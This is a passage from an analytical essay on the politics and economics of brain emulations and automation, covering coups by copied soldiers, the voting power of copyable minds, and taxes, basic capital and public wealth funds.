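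An army of ems might be harder to steal than an army of machines that obey anyone with the right password. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of automated forces as well as disable them. Em soldiers might recognise a false order and refuse it. But an attacker that controlled their computers could delete the ems and load its own soldiers into the same robots.

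All of these routes also depend on how much work humans still do. If the soldiers are copies but humans run the power stations, those humans can shut off the electricity the army runs on. A coup would become much easier once ems or AI systems had taken over both the security forces and the services those forces depend on.

### Owners and copies on private servers

Control of force also matters on a much smaller scale. The owner of a private server could do anything to the ems running on it, and outsiders might never find out. Large gaps in power have often led to abuse, and this gap would be larger than any in history. A slave could run away or fight back, but an em has no body unless its owner provides one, and the owner can pause it at any moment.

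A government could forbid such abuse and send inspectors. But governments protect people's rights partly because those people could otherwise strike, vote against them or revolt. Ems on private servers could do none of these things. Over time, the government might pay less attention to them and more to the owners, who could still influence it.

One reply is that the early ems could influence the laws, technology and culture while these were still new. If more than ten people were scanned at first, and eventually anybody who wanted to be, most ems would be ordinary people with an interest in decent treatment. If a few were dangerous, the others could band together against them, as people do now. Many capable people would also have time to plan, because they would see emulation coming for years.

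Free ems would have a strong personal reason to support inspections, because a thief could put a copy of any of them on a hidden server. They would also understand the technology and could work very fast. But this argument holds only if the first ems are free. If a firm owned them, as seems likely unless the law forbade it, they would have only as much influence as the firm allowed. And if modelling cells were the last obstacle, working ems could arrive before anyone had agreed on rules for them.

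## Democracy when labour loses its leverage and voters can be copied

An em on a private server can't strike or revolt. Human citizens could end up in a similar position, because an employer that can start replacements from a saved state loses very little when people stop work. Humans would still have the vote, but if ems could vote too, a clan might outvote them by making more copies.

### Why elites shared power

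During the nineteenth century, the rich in most Western countries let poorer men vote, even though this was likely to raise their own taxes. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich did this to avoid being overthrown. Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said in 1831 that he was reforming Parliament "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

The rich could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue. Suppose a poor citizen earns 10 a year, and taxing the rich would raise that to 16. A revolution would give her only 13 a year from then on, because the fighting would destroy property. Suppose also that the poor can threaten revolution only one year in five, perhaps when a slump brings crowds onto the streets.

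If the elite keeps power, it will pay the 6 only in dangerous years. She can expect an average of 11.2 a year, so she is better off revolting while she can. If she gets the vote, she can tax the rich every year and have 16, so she has no reason to revolt.

More frequent threats of revolution can make democracy less likely. If the poor could threaten revolution four years in five, the payments would give them an average income of 14.8, which they would accept, and the elite would stay in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson published *A Correction* to the paper in 2018, so the general reasoning is more reliable than the model's exact conditions.

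Cheap copying would weaken the threat behind this bargain. Aidt and Franck, who study Britain's 1832 reform, note that a threat need not lead to democracy if repression can preserve the existing order. Copied police could make repression cheap, and copied workers could keep the economy running during an uprising. Falling wages would give people more reason to revolt, but a revolt would be less likely to succeed.

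Trammell and Patel describe Garfinkel's 2021 conclusion that most people will lose their political power once AI takes away their economic power. But Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains only why elites grant the vote. It assumes that elites can't take the vote back, because parties form around the new voters and make them hard to exclude.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Robinson and Acemoglu (2005) also ask when elites overthrow a democracy. They expect landowners to be more willing than factory owners to back a coup, because land is easier to tax and disorder damages it less. Like landowners, the owners of an em economy would lose little from disorder, since human unrest would hardly interrupt production. But they could move their machines abroad to escape taxes, so democracy would threaten them less. The theory therefore doesn't clearly imply that they would try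 to overthrow democracy.

### What the historical evidence supports

A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign of the threat at home. They studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. A revolution in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in nearby countries, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year was 4%, that would raise it to about 7%. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers of the world, unite!*, found little support for the rival theory that economic development brings democracy by itself.

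Fear of revolution clearly mattered, but a revolution doesn't have to come from workers whom employers need. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) provide more direct evidence about labour in *Who Revolts?*, which compares opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 by who took part in them. Campaigns by industrial workers led to democracy more often, and the link held up when the study allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class campaigns was mixed.

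According to a summary of this research from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, peasant revolts rarely brought democratic reform. In its account, Egypt's Arab Spring uprising relied mainly on middle-class professionals, while in Tunisia organised labour helped negotiate a peaceful transition. But Tunisia's unions were still active in 2021, when the president suspended parliament and began to dismantle the country's democracy.

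South Africa shows how labour's leverage can work. In 1985, 240,000 workers took part in 390 strikes. As Robinson and Acemoglu describe, strikes cut deeply into profits, and prominent white businessmen began meeting the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid. An employer with saved states of good workers could have replaced the strikers by running copies of those workers.

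Labour's leverage doesn't explain every case. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, but its workers got a welfare state decades before full parliamentary democracy in 1919. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that constant pressure from the left made promises of future benefits believable. South Korea and Taiwan responded to the threat of communist revolution by redistributing land, including half of South Korea's farmland, and became democracies only much later.

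Women's suffrage is a more important exception, because a very large group evidently won the vote without threatening revolution. *Conquered or Granted?*, which covers the whole world since the first representative institutions, finds that governments extended the vote to poorer classes because of revolutionary threats, but to women because parties competed for their support. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on changing social values, but agree that Britain's suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution.

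Pensioners also keep a lot of political influence without any labour to withdraw, though it helps that most workers expect to retire one day.

The evidence supports a modest version of Garfinkel's argument. Strikes and unrest helped poorer men win the vote, and people without that leverage would find it harder to win the vote today. It is much less clear that people who already have the vote would lose it.

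The right to vote strongly affects how income is distributed. British taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales fell from a Gini coefficient of 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, though a growing share of skilled workers was another major cause.

### States that don't need their citizens

Democracy could also weaken without anybody abolishing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues this about AI, but most of the argument applies to any cheap replacement for human workers. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced. This gives even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If machines take over these roles, governments lose that reason.

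Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from human work. If a tenth of workers stop working in protest, it loses 8% of its revenue. If ems and their hardware later provide 98% and humans only 2%, the same protest costs it 0.2%.

Elections could continue while citizens gradually lost influence over government, even if they became richer than ever. Politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them and draft laws, until the laws became too complicated for voters to judge. Each step would save money or help the country keep up with its rivals. Companies that profited could use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and so profit further.

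Acemoglu sees an early version of this in the United States. He thinks the loss of industrial jobs has left a stranded working class more alienated from the country's institutions, according to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*.

Voters might notice what was happening and act while they still had leverage, for example by requiring human judges and police officers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries which kept humans in these jobs would fall behind those that didn't. That pressure is real but would probably take years to build up.

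If ems were free, the state would still depend on workers, but the workers would be ems instead of humans. The state would have good reason to listen to the ems who paid its taxes and ran its offices, which might harm humans. A clan that owned its hardware and supplied most of the country's judges could close the courts by refusing to work. If it rented the hardware instead, it would have much less leverage, because the owner could delete the strikers and load a rival clan.

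Oil states, which political scientists call *rentier states*, partly test this argument because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that citizens who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and that rulers use the revenue to keep the army and other elites loyal.

The Gulf monarchies fit this description. Their citizens live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out. The monarchies also resemble an economy of copied workers in that foreigners who can't vote do most of the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population.

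Other countries with resource wealth have stayed democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds for decades, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades while oil paid for much of the state, but its democracy then collapsed.

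Many oil states were autocratic before they found oil, so simply comparing them with other countries can't show what oil caused. The cases above suggest that a democracy can survive a large fall in its dependence on taxpayers if its institutions are already strong. But even Norway needs people to staff its hospitals and army, so it is only a weak guide to a state that needs almost nobody.

### Whether the power to do damage could replace the power to strike

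Trammell and Patel are more optimistic. They argue that people can have power because they can destroy things, even when nobody needs them to produce anything. New technology may let many more people do serious damage, for example by engineering a virus. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can spread enough power to give everyone a say in the laws, but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this with going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

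They also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to keep taxes on earnings low to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. This is probably right, but it only helps if the government wants to redistribute. Easier redistribution would also give the rich more to fear from poorer voters, and so a stronger motive to weaken democracy.

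The power to do damage would be a poor replacement for strikes. A strike puts more pressure on a government when more people join it, but one person is enough to release a virus. If 100 million people could each release one, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be about 10% a year. If each had a one-in-100-million chance, it would be about 63%. A single person could also threaten a release to demand something that everyone else opposed.

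A comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, apparently by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes two further objections. The first is that biological weapons endanger humans much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. The second is that if the threat did work, rulers would see a large free population as a danger and try to reduce it.

Humans could threaten power stations and chip factories instead, which would hurt ems and their owners more directly. But the owners could protect those sites cheaply with copied guards. The comment's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a government that fears sabotage wants people disarmed and closely watched, while one that depends on workers wants them healthy and numerous. The threat of destruction might win concessions for a while, but rulers would always have a reason to remove people's ability to carry it out.

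### What a vote costs when voters can be copied

Even if elections stayed free and governments obeyed the results, copying voters could change who won. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. Shulman and Bostrom have since warned that digital minds could multiply quickly enough to take control of a democracy.

Suppose a country has 3 million human voters and 500 clans of free ems, each with 2,000 members, so ems cast a quarter of the votes. Just before an election, one clan makes a million more copies. If every copy can vote, the clan's share of the vote rises from 0.05% to 20%, which is enough to decide almost any close contest.

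A clan could add votes very cheaply by copying voters, because each copy has to run only long enough to vote. At an upkeep of $10,000 a year, 15 minutes of running time costs about 29 cents, so a million votes would cost about $285,000. The clan could run all the copies in turn on 10,000 machines in 25 hours.

The country could require voters to have been running for at least a year. That would raise the cost to $10 billion, but the copies could work during that year. Because wages would be close to the cost of upkeep, their earnings would cover nearly all of the $10 billion.

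### Four ways to count votes

The table shows the election result under four possible rules, after the clan has made its million copies. The rule based on computing counts each human as one unit, the same as an em running at human speed.

| Rule | Clan's share of votes | Humans' share | What each late copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 20% | 60% | One vote |
| One vote per original person | 0.00003% | 99.98% | About a millionth of a vote |
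| One vote per unit of computing | 20% | 60% | One vote at human speed, less if slower |
| A fixed quota of 2,000 votes per clan | 0.05% | 75% | No vote |

Giving every mind a vote treats late copies fairly but rewards whichever clan copies fastest. Other clans would have to make more copies or lose influence. If each of the 500 clans added a million copies, humans would have only 0.6% of the votes.

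If each original person gets one vote, shared among all their copies, nobody gains votes by making more copies. Hanson expected that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures, so they might still be heard. But the 2 million ems in the example would share only 500 votes, and Hanson's warning about segregated groups would apply to them. Members of a clan also become less alike over time. A copy that has spent 40 years running a hospital may want different laws from one that started last week, yet the two would share a single vote that can't represent both.

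The choice between these two rules depends partly on the purpose of voting. If elections are meant to pool people's judgement, a million new copies of one person add almost nothing, because they all think alike. But if votes are meant to protect people from bad laws, each copy has a strong claim to one, because each has its own life at stake.

If votes are allocated by units of computing, a clan gains none by dividing its existing 2,000 units among a million slow copies. But it can still buy influence by renting more hardware, and a million units would cost about $27 million for a day. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would get 1,000 votes. Even if nobody were trying to win an election, ems would outvote the 3 million humans in less than two and a half years if em hardware grew from 1 million units and doubled every 18 months. If the votes went to the hardware's owners instead of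 the ems using it, owners would vote in proportion to their hardware, as a company's shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

A fixed quota protects humans and other clans from a sudden influx of voters, without stopping anyone from making more workers. It mainly harms the late copies, who have the same memories as the clan's voters but no vote. A fairer version would divide the clan's 2,000 votes equally among its 1,002,000 members, giving each about 0.002 of a vote. Every copy would then have some say, and the clan would still gain no votes by copying its members before an election.

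A government could reward loyal clans with larger quotas, so whoever set the quotas might choose the electorate. Unchanging quotas would also become unfair as some clans grew and others shrank. After Britain's 1832 reform, 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters each, while large cities had few seats for their size. Shared votes that increase slowly, on a schedule set years in advance, would probably be the least bad of these options.

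None of these rules helps if somebody else controls the ems. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, after a long history of voter intimidation. In Germany, votes were spoken aloud and rural landlords could control them. A secret ballot wouldn't protect an owned em, because its owner could start a copy before the election and ask how it planned to vote. The owner could then run only the ems that planned to vote as the owner wanted. Giving these ems the vote would in practice give their owners more votes.

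Free ems might be able to demand the vote even if humans opposed it. Once ems did most of the work, humans would depend on them as the old propertied elite depended on its workers. Copies of one person could probably organise a strike faster than any nineteenth-century union could.

If humans made concessions early, they would have more influence over the rules. Robinson and Acemoglu describe how South Africa's white government negotiated the end of apartheid while it was still dominant, and secured a share of cabinet posts for any party that won at least 20 seats. But the permanent constitution of 1996 omitted this guarantee, and humans who became a small minority of voters could lose their protections the same way.

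## Spreading ownership and taxing capital

Voters who still have influence over their government can use that influence to limit concentrated wealth. They can change who owns the hardware, land and companies, or leave ownership alone and tax the income those assets produce. People could receive the same amount either way, but only changing ownership changes who controls the assets.

### A tax on copies

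In 1994, Hanson proposed that people trade part of their future wages for fund shares before wages fell. He also suggested that governments could tax uploads and copies to compensate the people who lose out. The tax would slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads. Hanson also recommends diversifying in case human-level AI comes before uploads, and tells people who can't diversify to save more.

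In a footnote, he admits that if we count each copy separately, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

The earlier example helps identify who would bear the cost. Each copy costs 1 to maintain, copying stops at 10,000 copies, and the owners of land and factories receive 10,000. Suppose the government charges 1 a year for every copy. A copy must then earn 2 to survive, so the number of copies settles at 2,500. The government collects 2,500, and the land and factory owners' income drops to 5,000.

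The remaining copies pay the tax but are no poorer than before, because they already had nothing left after upkeep. The losers are the landowners and factory owners, who lose 5,000, and the copies that can no longer run. If the tax is introduced after all 10,000 copies exist, 7,500 of them can't pay for their hardware. Hanson warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads would be unwise because they could lead to conflict, and this tax would give uploads a strong reason to revolt.

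| Policy | Copies | Revenue | Left for owners of land and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| A charge of 1 per copy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| A 25% tax on income from land and factories | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

The tax in the last row raises the same amount at half the cost to the owners, and no copy has to shut down. But the example assumes a fixed amount of land and factories. A tax on factories might lead real owners to build fewer of them, so the argument works best for land.

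A government could also cap the number of copies at 2,500 and auction the permits. Bidders would pay up to 1 for each, so the result would match the second row. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar 2026 proposal for AI, in which governments would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits and pay the revenue to citizens. They expect permits to be harder to evade than a tax, because a company would have to buy them before it builds anything.

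### Paying everyone an income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. Growiec and colleagues study its effects with a formula for disposable income. Leaving out foreign ownership, it is

income = (1 − t_K) × capital income + (1 − t_H) × wages + (1 − t_S) × AI income + T

where T is the basic income and the t terms are the tax rates on each source. T is the same for everyone, so its effect on inequality depends mostly on which tax pays for it.

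Suppose one owner receives 100 from capital and nine workers earn 10 each. The government pays all ten people a basic income of 4, which costs 40.

| Source of the money | Owner's income | Each worker's income |
|---|---|---|
| No basic income | 100 | 10 |
| Tax on wages | 104 | 9.6 |
| Tax on capital income | 64 | 14 |
| A gift from outside the economy | 104 | 14 |

A basic income paid for by wage taxes makes the workers poorer, because the owner receives it without contributing. The last row shows why Growiec and colleagues call a basic income by itself "neutral". Everyone gains 4, so the gap between owner and worker stays at 90, although the ratio of the owner's income to a worker's falls from 10 to 7.4.

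Once almost all income comes from capital, a flat tax at rate t, with the revenue shared equally, multiplies the Gini coefficient by 1 − t. Lowering the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.42, the present American level before redistribution, would take a tax of 44%. If income became as unequal as share ownership is today, with a Gini of 0.9, reaching 0.42 would take a tax of 53%. Both figures assume that nobody hides income or saves less because of the tax.

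The payment also has to grow with the economy. In Hanson's model of machine workers, output grows about 90-fold in ten years. If the population stayed the same, a fixed payment that started at 10% of average income would fall to about 0.1%. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to capital income, but they expect owners to lobby for slower increases.

### Giving everyone capital

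Universal basic capital gives each person a share in productive assets instead of a cash payment. If a scheme held a fraction q of all capital in equal shares, and the distribution of the rest didn't change, it would multiply the wealth Gini by 1 − q. In a fully automated economy, equal shares in 44% of all capital would reduce income inequality as much as the 44% tax.

Of the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare, universal basic capital is the only one that makes ownership itself more equal. Under a tax, a few people still own the machines, and they have a strong incentive to understate the machines' value, move them abroad or campaign against the tax.

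Equal ownership would last only if people were barred from selling their shares, because some people save more than others. Russia gave its citizens tradable privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans secured on the shares, since a borrower who defaulted would otherwise lose them.

Universal basic capital keeps pace with the growing capital stock only if the scheme's assets grow as fast as everyone else's, not automatically, as Growiec and colleagues say. Suppose a public fund and private owners each hold half of all capital and earn 20% a year, and the private owners save 90% of their income. After 40 years, the fund's share falls to about 23% if it pays out 5% of its value each year, and to below 0.1% if it pays out everything it earns. Unless it keeps receiving new shares, the fund can keep its half only by paying out no more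 than 2% of its value a year, the same percentage of their capital that the private owners spend.

The scheme also needs a rule about who gets a share. If every mind got one, clans would gain by making more copies, just as they did from the stipend for every copy in the earlier example. Giving one share to each original person would avoid this.

### Taxing hardware or taxing software

Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI services to lose their effect over time. In the short run, such a tax might reduce inequality more than a tax on hardware, because fewer people own leading AI models. But once software's share of income falls towards zero, as their model predicts, the tax would raise almost no revenue.

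Wossnig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion when he simulates foreign AI owners who keep charging well above cost. The owners collect the markup as licence fees, while competition removes most of the profit from robots.

| Tax | Total revenue from capital and AI, share of output | Capital owned by foreigners in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
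| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

These results assume that foreign owners spend their profits on the country's assets. The taxes could also reduce the supply of AI. When Wossnig allows for this, output falls to about 78% of its level without the taxes.

For emulations, either side could be right. A tax on hardware would capture the surplus if machines were scarce, but would miss most of it if one party owned the only good saved state. A government that doesn't know which case it will face would do better to tax unusually high profits wherever they appear.

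Economists call such profits *rents*, meaning income beyond what it takes to get someone to do the work or make the investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend taxing rents heavily because the tax doesn't discourage anything useful. In the worked example, the clan that limits itself to 2,500 copies makes a profit of 2,500. A 60% tax on that profit would raise 1,500, and the clan would still do best with 2,500 copies. But the investors who paid for the original scan need some of that profit to recover their money. If they had expected the tax, they might not have funded the scan.

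Recent American proposals mostly target software. Wossnig reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge on each token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure usage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. The revenue levy looks more practical than the token charge because companies define their own tokens and could redefine them to reduce their tax bills. The price of a token has also fallen so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either far too high or negligible.

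Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use. Growiec and colleagues point out that electricity is easy to meter. It is also part of an em's upkeep, so a tax on it would work partly like a tax on copies.

### Taxing land and other natural resources

Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount that exists. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of all income. If landowners had to pay more than their land could earn, nobody would want to own it.

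Sharing out that 5% equally would lower an income Gini of 0.75 only to about 0.71. It could still prevent poverty if the economy grew quickly, because after Hanson's 90-fold growth, 5% of output would be about 4.5 times today's total output. If land became scarce enough to push wages down, land's share of income would rise, so the tax would raise more money when people most needed it.

### Taxing what people spend

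Today's governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + ε × L)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to changes in after-tax pay. With ε at 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 49% of output when labour's share is 65%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. American taxes raise about 25% of output, which wage taxes alone couldn't do once labour's share fell below about 29%.

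They recommend relying on consumption taxes instead. A constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. A 100% tax on top of every price has the same effect as a one-time 50% tax on existing wealth plus a 50% tax on wages. If nobody earned wages and the government shared out the revenue equally, raising the rate would bring everyone's consumption closer together. In practice, high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home.

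Trammell and Patel object that a flat consumption tax doesn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated. An owner who reinvests almost everything pays almost no tax for decades while gaining control of more and more machines. If the rich expect a later government to lower the tax, they can also delay spending until then.

A consumption tax could also reward companies for keeping ems as property. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that people buy for themselves but exempt those that businesses use in production. If a company owned an em, the em's computing would be an exempt business cost, but a free em who rented the same computer to live on might have to pay the tax. A tax-free allowance equal to an em's upkeep would fix this.

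Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and spend the proceeds on their own goals. A tax on human consumption would miss most of this economy, so they would tax the AIs' capital directly. The best tax rate is lower when people are more patient, because capital left alone produces more to tax later. In their simplest version, the tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time, the tax rate rises to about 11% in one example. These calculations give no weight to what the AIs want, which would be hard to justify if the owners were free ems.

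### Slowing the growth of large fortunes

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large fortunes at higher rates than small ones, because this keeps both income and control of the machines widely spread. They admit that when capital can do all the work, the economy grows as fast as people save, so a tax that discourages saving slows growth for as long as it lasts.

If an owner earns 20% a year on her capital and saves 90% of that income, her capital grows by 18% a year. A 50% tax on her income would cut that growth to 9%. After 40 years, she would have about 37 times her original capital instead of about 1,300 times. The loss to the whole economy would be smaller if the recipients of the tax money saved some of it.

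A tax on inheritances should do less harm. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. People also tend to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, so a tax on heirs does less to discourage saving. The revenue could top up small inheritances or give every child a starting sum.

Inheritance taxes would work badly on ems, who might never die. If an em shut down her original and carried on as a copy, tax officials would also have to decide whether the copy was an heir or the same person. A yearly tax on wealth would avoid that question.

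Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. American charitable foundations already have to spend 5%, but that would hardly restrain them if returns were much higher. In the earlier example, one saver spent 2% of her wealth a year and the other spent 8%. A minimum of 8% would stop the first saver's fortune from growing faster than the second's.

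The rule would need a strict definition of spending, because rich people could buy things that resemble investments, such as research. A rich em could meet the requirement by paying to run more copies of herself, and her clan would then own a larger workforce.

The government might also need the opposite rule, a limit on how fast people can spend their capital, to protect those who have little. In an economy without wages, someone who spends all their capital has no way to earn it back.

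Governments could also narrow the gap in returns by making it easier for small savers to pool their money or for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel mention Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few large companies that anyone could buy shares in and that governments would regulate like utilities.

### Why a wealth tax did so well in a simulation

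Wossnig compares taxes on wealth with taxes on income in his model of an automated economy. A yearly wealth tax of 1% lowers the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.19, and a 2% tax lowers it to 0.15. An income tax combined with a basic income lowers it only to about 0.58.

In the model, owners declare less wealth as the tax rate rises, and about 2% of household wealth moves abroad for each percentage point of tax. Counting the wealth held abroad changes the Gini by no more than about 0.01.

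A small wealth tax has a large effect. If a government shares out the revenue equally and people save it, the tax acts like the pull towards the average in Hanson's equation for individual fortunes. When fortunes swing by 20% a year and nothing else pulls them towards the average, a 2% tax raises the tail exponent from 1 to 2. Among 7 billion people, the richest person's share of all wealth would then fall from about 4% to less than 0.001%.

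The poor result for income taxes is harder to explain, because the two kinds of tax can take the same amount. If an asset earns 5% a year, a 2% tax on its value costs the owner as much as a 40% tax on its income. At least three features of the simulation favour the wealth tax:

- Competition drives the ordinary return on capital to almost nothing once the economy has automated. An income tax then has little to collect, but a wealth tax can still take the shares themselves.
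- Owners can hand shares to the state at their accounting value. In reality, they might have to sell assets in a hurry, which would lower the price.
- The Gini measures wealth. A basic income that people spend makes their incomes more equal but adds nothing to their savings.

Wossnig acknowledges that the result partly reflects how his model produces inequality. In an economy of copied workers, returns might stay high for much longer. At a 20% return, a 30% income tax would take 6% of an owner's wealth each year, three times as much as the 2% wealth tax. In such an economy, people build up wealth only if they receive assets or save what they are paid.

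### How quickly capital could leave

A country that taxes capital may lose it to one that doesn't. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country.

If each country starts with 1 unit of capital and all returns are reinvested, the total after t years is 2 × (1 + r)^t, where r is the return. The high-tax country still has 1 unit. The low-tax country has twice as much when the total reaches 3, which happens after

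t = ln 1.5 / ln(1 + r).

At a 5% return, this takes 8.3 years. At 100%, it takes seven months.

Old machines also lose value, and the investor won't replace them in the high-tax country. The last column assumes that they lose 30% of their value a year, the rate given earlier for AI hardware, and that r is the return after replacing the lost value.

| Return | Time if machines keep their value | Time if they lose 30% a year |
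|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

Capital could leave a high-tax country quickly even if the economy grew no faster than today's. Many factories now stay in such countries partly because they need skilled workers. An owner of emulations could send the workers abroad as files and run them on any available computer. Eventually the computers might be in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

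One defence is to base a tax on where customers live. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 plan for universal basic capital by M. B. Garman, in which large companies would hand over shares according to their sales in the country. A company that moved its computers abroad would still owe shares as long as it kept selling there. This works best for countries with large markets, and other governments may retaliate on behalf of their own companies. The United States has threatened tariffs over taxes on digital services, and Canada has repealed its digital services tax.

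International agreement would work better. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on certain payments if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Such pressure works on small tax havens but might not on one that attracted enough machines to outgrow every other country.

### Public funds

Governments tend to change their tax systems after the economy has changed. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value-added taxes later. A public investment fund works better if it starts before the economy changes, because shares in AI or emulation companies will be expensive once everyone expects these technologies to replace workers.

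Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds as a kind of insurance. If machines replace workers, the shares should pay well just when people need the money. If they don't, the shares may do poorly, but people will still have their wages. Companies could also adopt windfall clauses, which commit them in advance to sharing exceptionally large profits.

The largest recent proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

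This is far too little to replace a wage. At the same payout rate, an income of $40,000 per person would require a fund of about $270 trillion, which is more than all American households own today. The fund could reach that size in about nine years if the companies' value grew as fast as output in Hanson's model, but it would take many decades with ordinary growth.

Existing funds give some idea of what to expect. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* puts Norway's oil fund at $2.3 trillion, or roughly $400,000 for each Norwegian. The fund helps pay for public services. Alaska's oil fund pays residents directly, typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

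People who can't sell their share of a public fund depend on politicians to keep paying them, much as they would with a basic income. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor cut the dividend from the state's fund by about half, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Stronger legal rights to the payments would help, but only while courts could enforce them.

In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), the blogger Cameron objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that finance sovereign wealth funds like Norway's. The objection has some force, because Norway could save money from oil under its own seabed, while a government without a surplus has to borrow, raise taxes or take shares from their owners. Borrowing pays off only if the shares earn more than the interest. Taking shares costs the government nothing at first, but investors who expect it to happen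 again may invest elsewhere.

Some AI companies favour the idea. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, according to Tom's Hardware. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that depended on their dividends might well hesitate to regulate them.

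With emulations, this conflict of interest would extend to the public. If the fund's companies owned ems, every citizen's payment would depend partly on keeping those ems as property. Freeing them would reduce the payments of voters who might otherwise have supported it.

Under Sanders's bill, the fund's shares would also carry votes. Seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would manage the fund, and they could use those votes to block companies' decisions. That would give the public some control over powerful companies. It could also give a president with a loyal Senate great influence over the companies that supplied the country's copied police and soldiers. Shares without votes would avoid this danger and pay the same dividends, but they would leave the founders in charge.

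## Rules on copying, on command of force and between countries

Taxes and public funds change who gets paid, but whoever controls the saved states still decides how many copies to run and whose orders they follow. Governments could limit those decisions directly, though many such rules would fail if one large country refused to adopt them.

### Limits on copying

In his email debate with Hanson, Hughes supported legal limits on how many copies uploads could make. He argued that only people who already exist have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. He also wanted labour laws, such as one reserving at least 30% of each upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson thought creating a life worth living was good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives should count against any policy that greatly raised wages.

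In the earlier example, 10,000 copies work for a wage of 1, which just covers their upkeep. Several rules could hold the number of copies at 2,500 and the wage at 2, leaving a total surplus of 2,500 above upkeep.

| Rule | Who gets the surplus | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free quotas for existing clans | The clans or their owners | A licensing office | Clans lobby for bigger quotas and keep newcomers out |
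| Licences sold at auction | The government | A licensing office | The government sells too many because it needs the money |
| A minimum wage of 2 | The copies, if they are free | Labour inspectors | Copies secretly work for less |
| A complete ban | Nobody, because there are no copies | Police | Copying moves abroad or into hiding |

The minimum wage works like a quota because another copy would add less than 2 to output, so nobody would hire it. If a company owns the copies, it pays the wage to itself and keeps the surplus.

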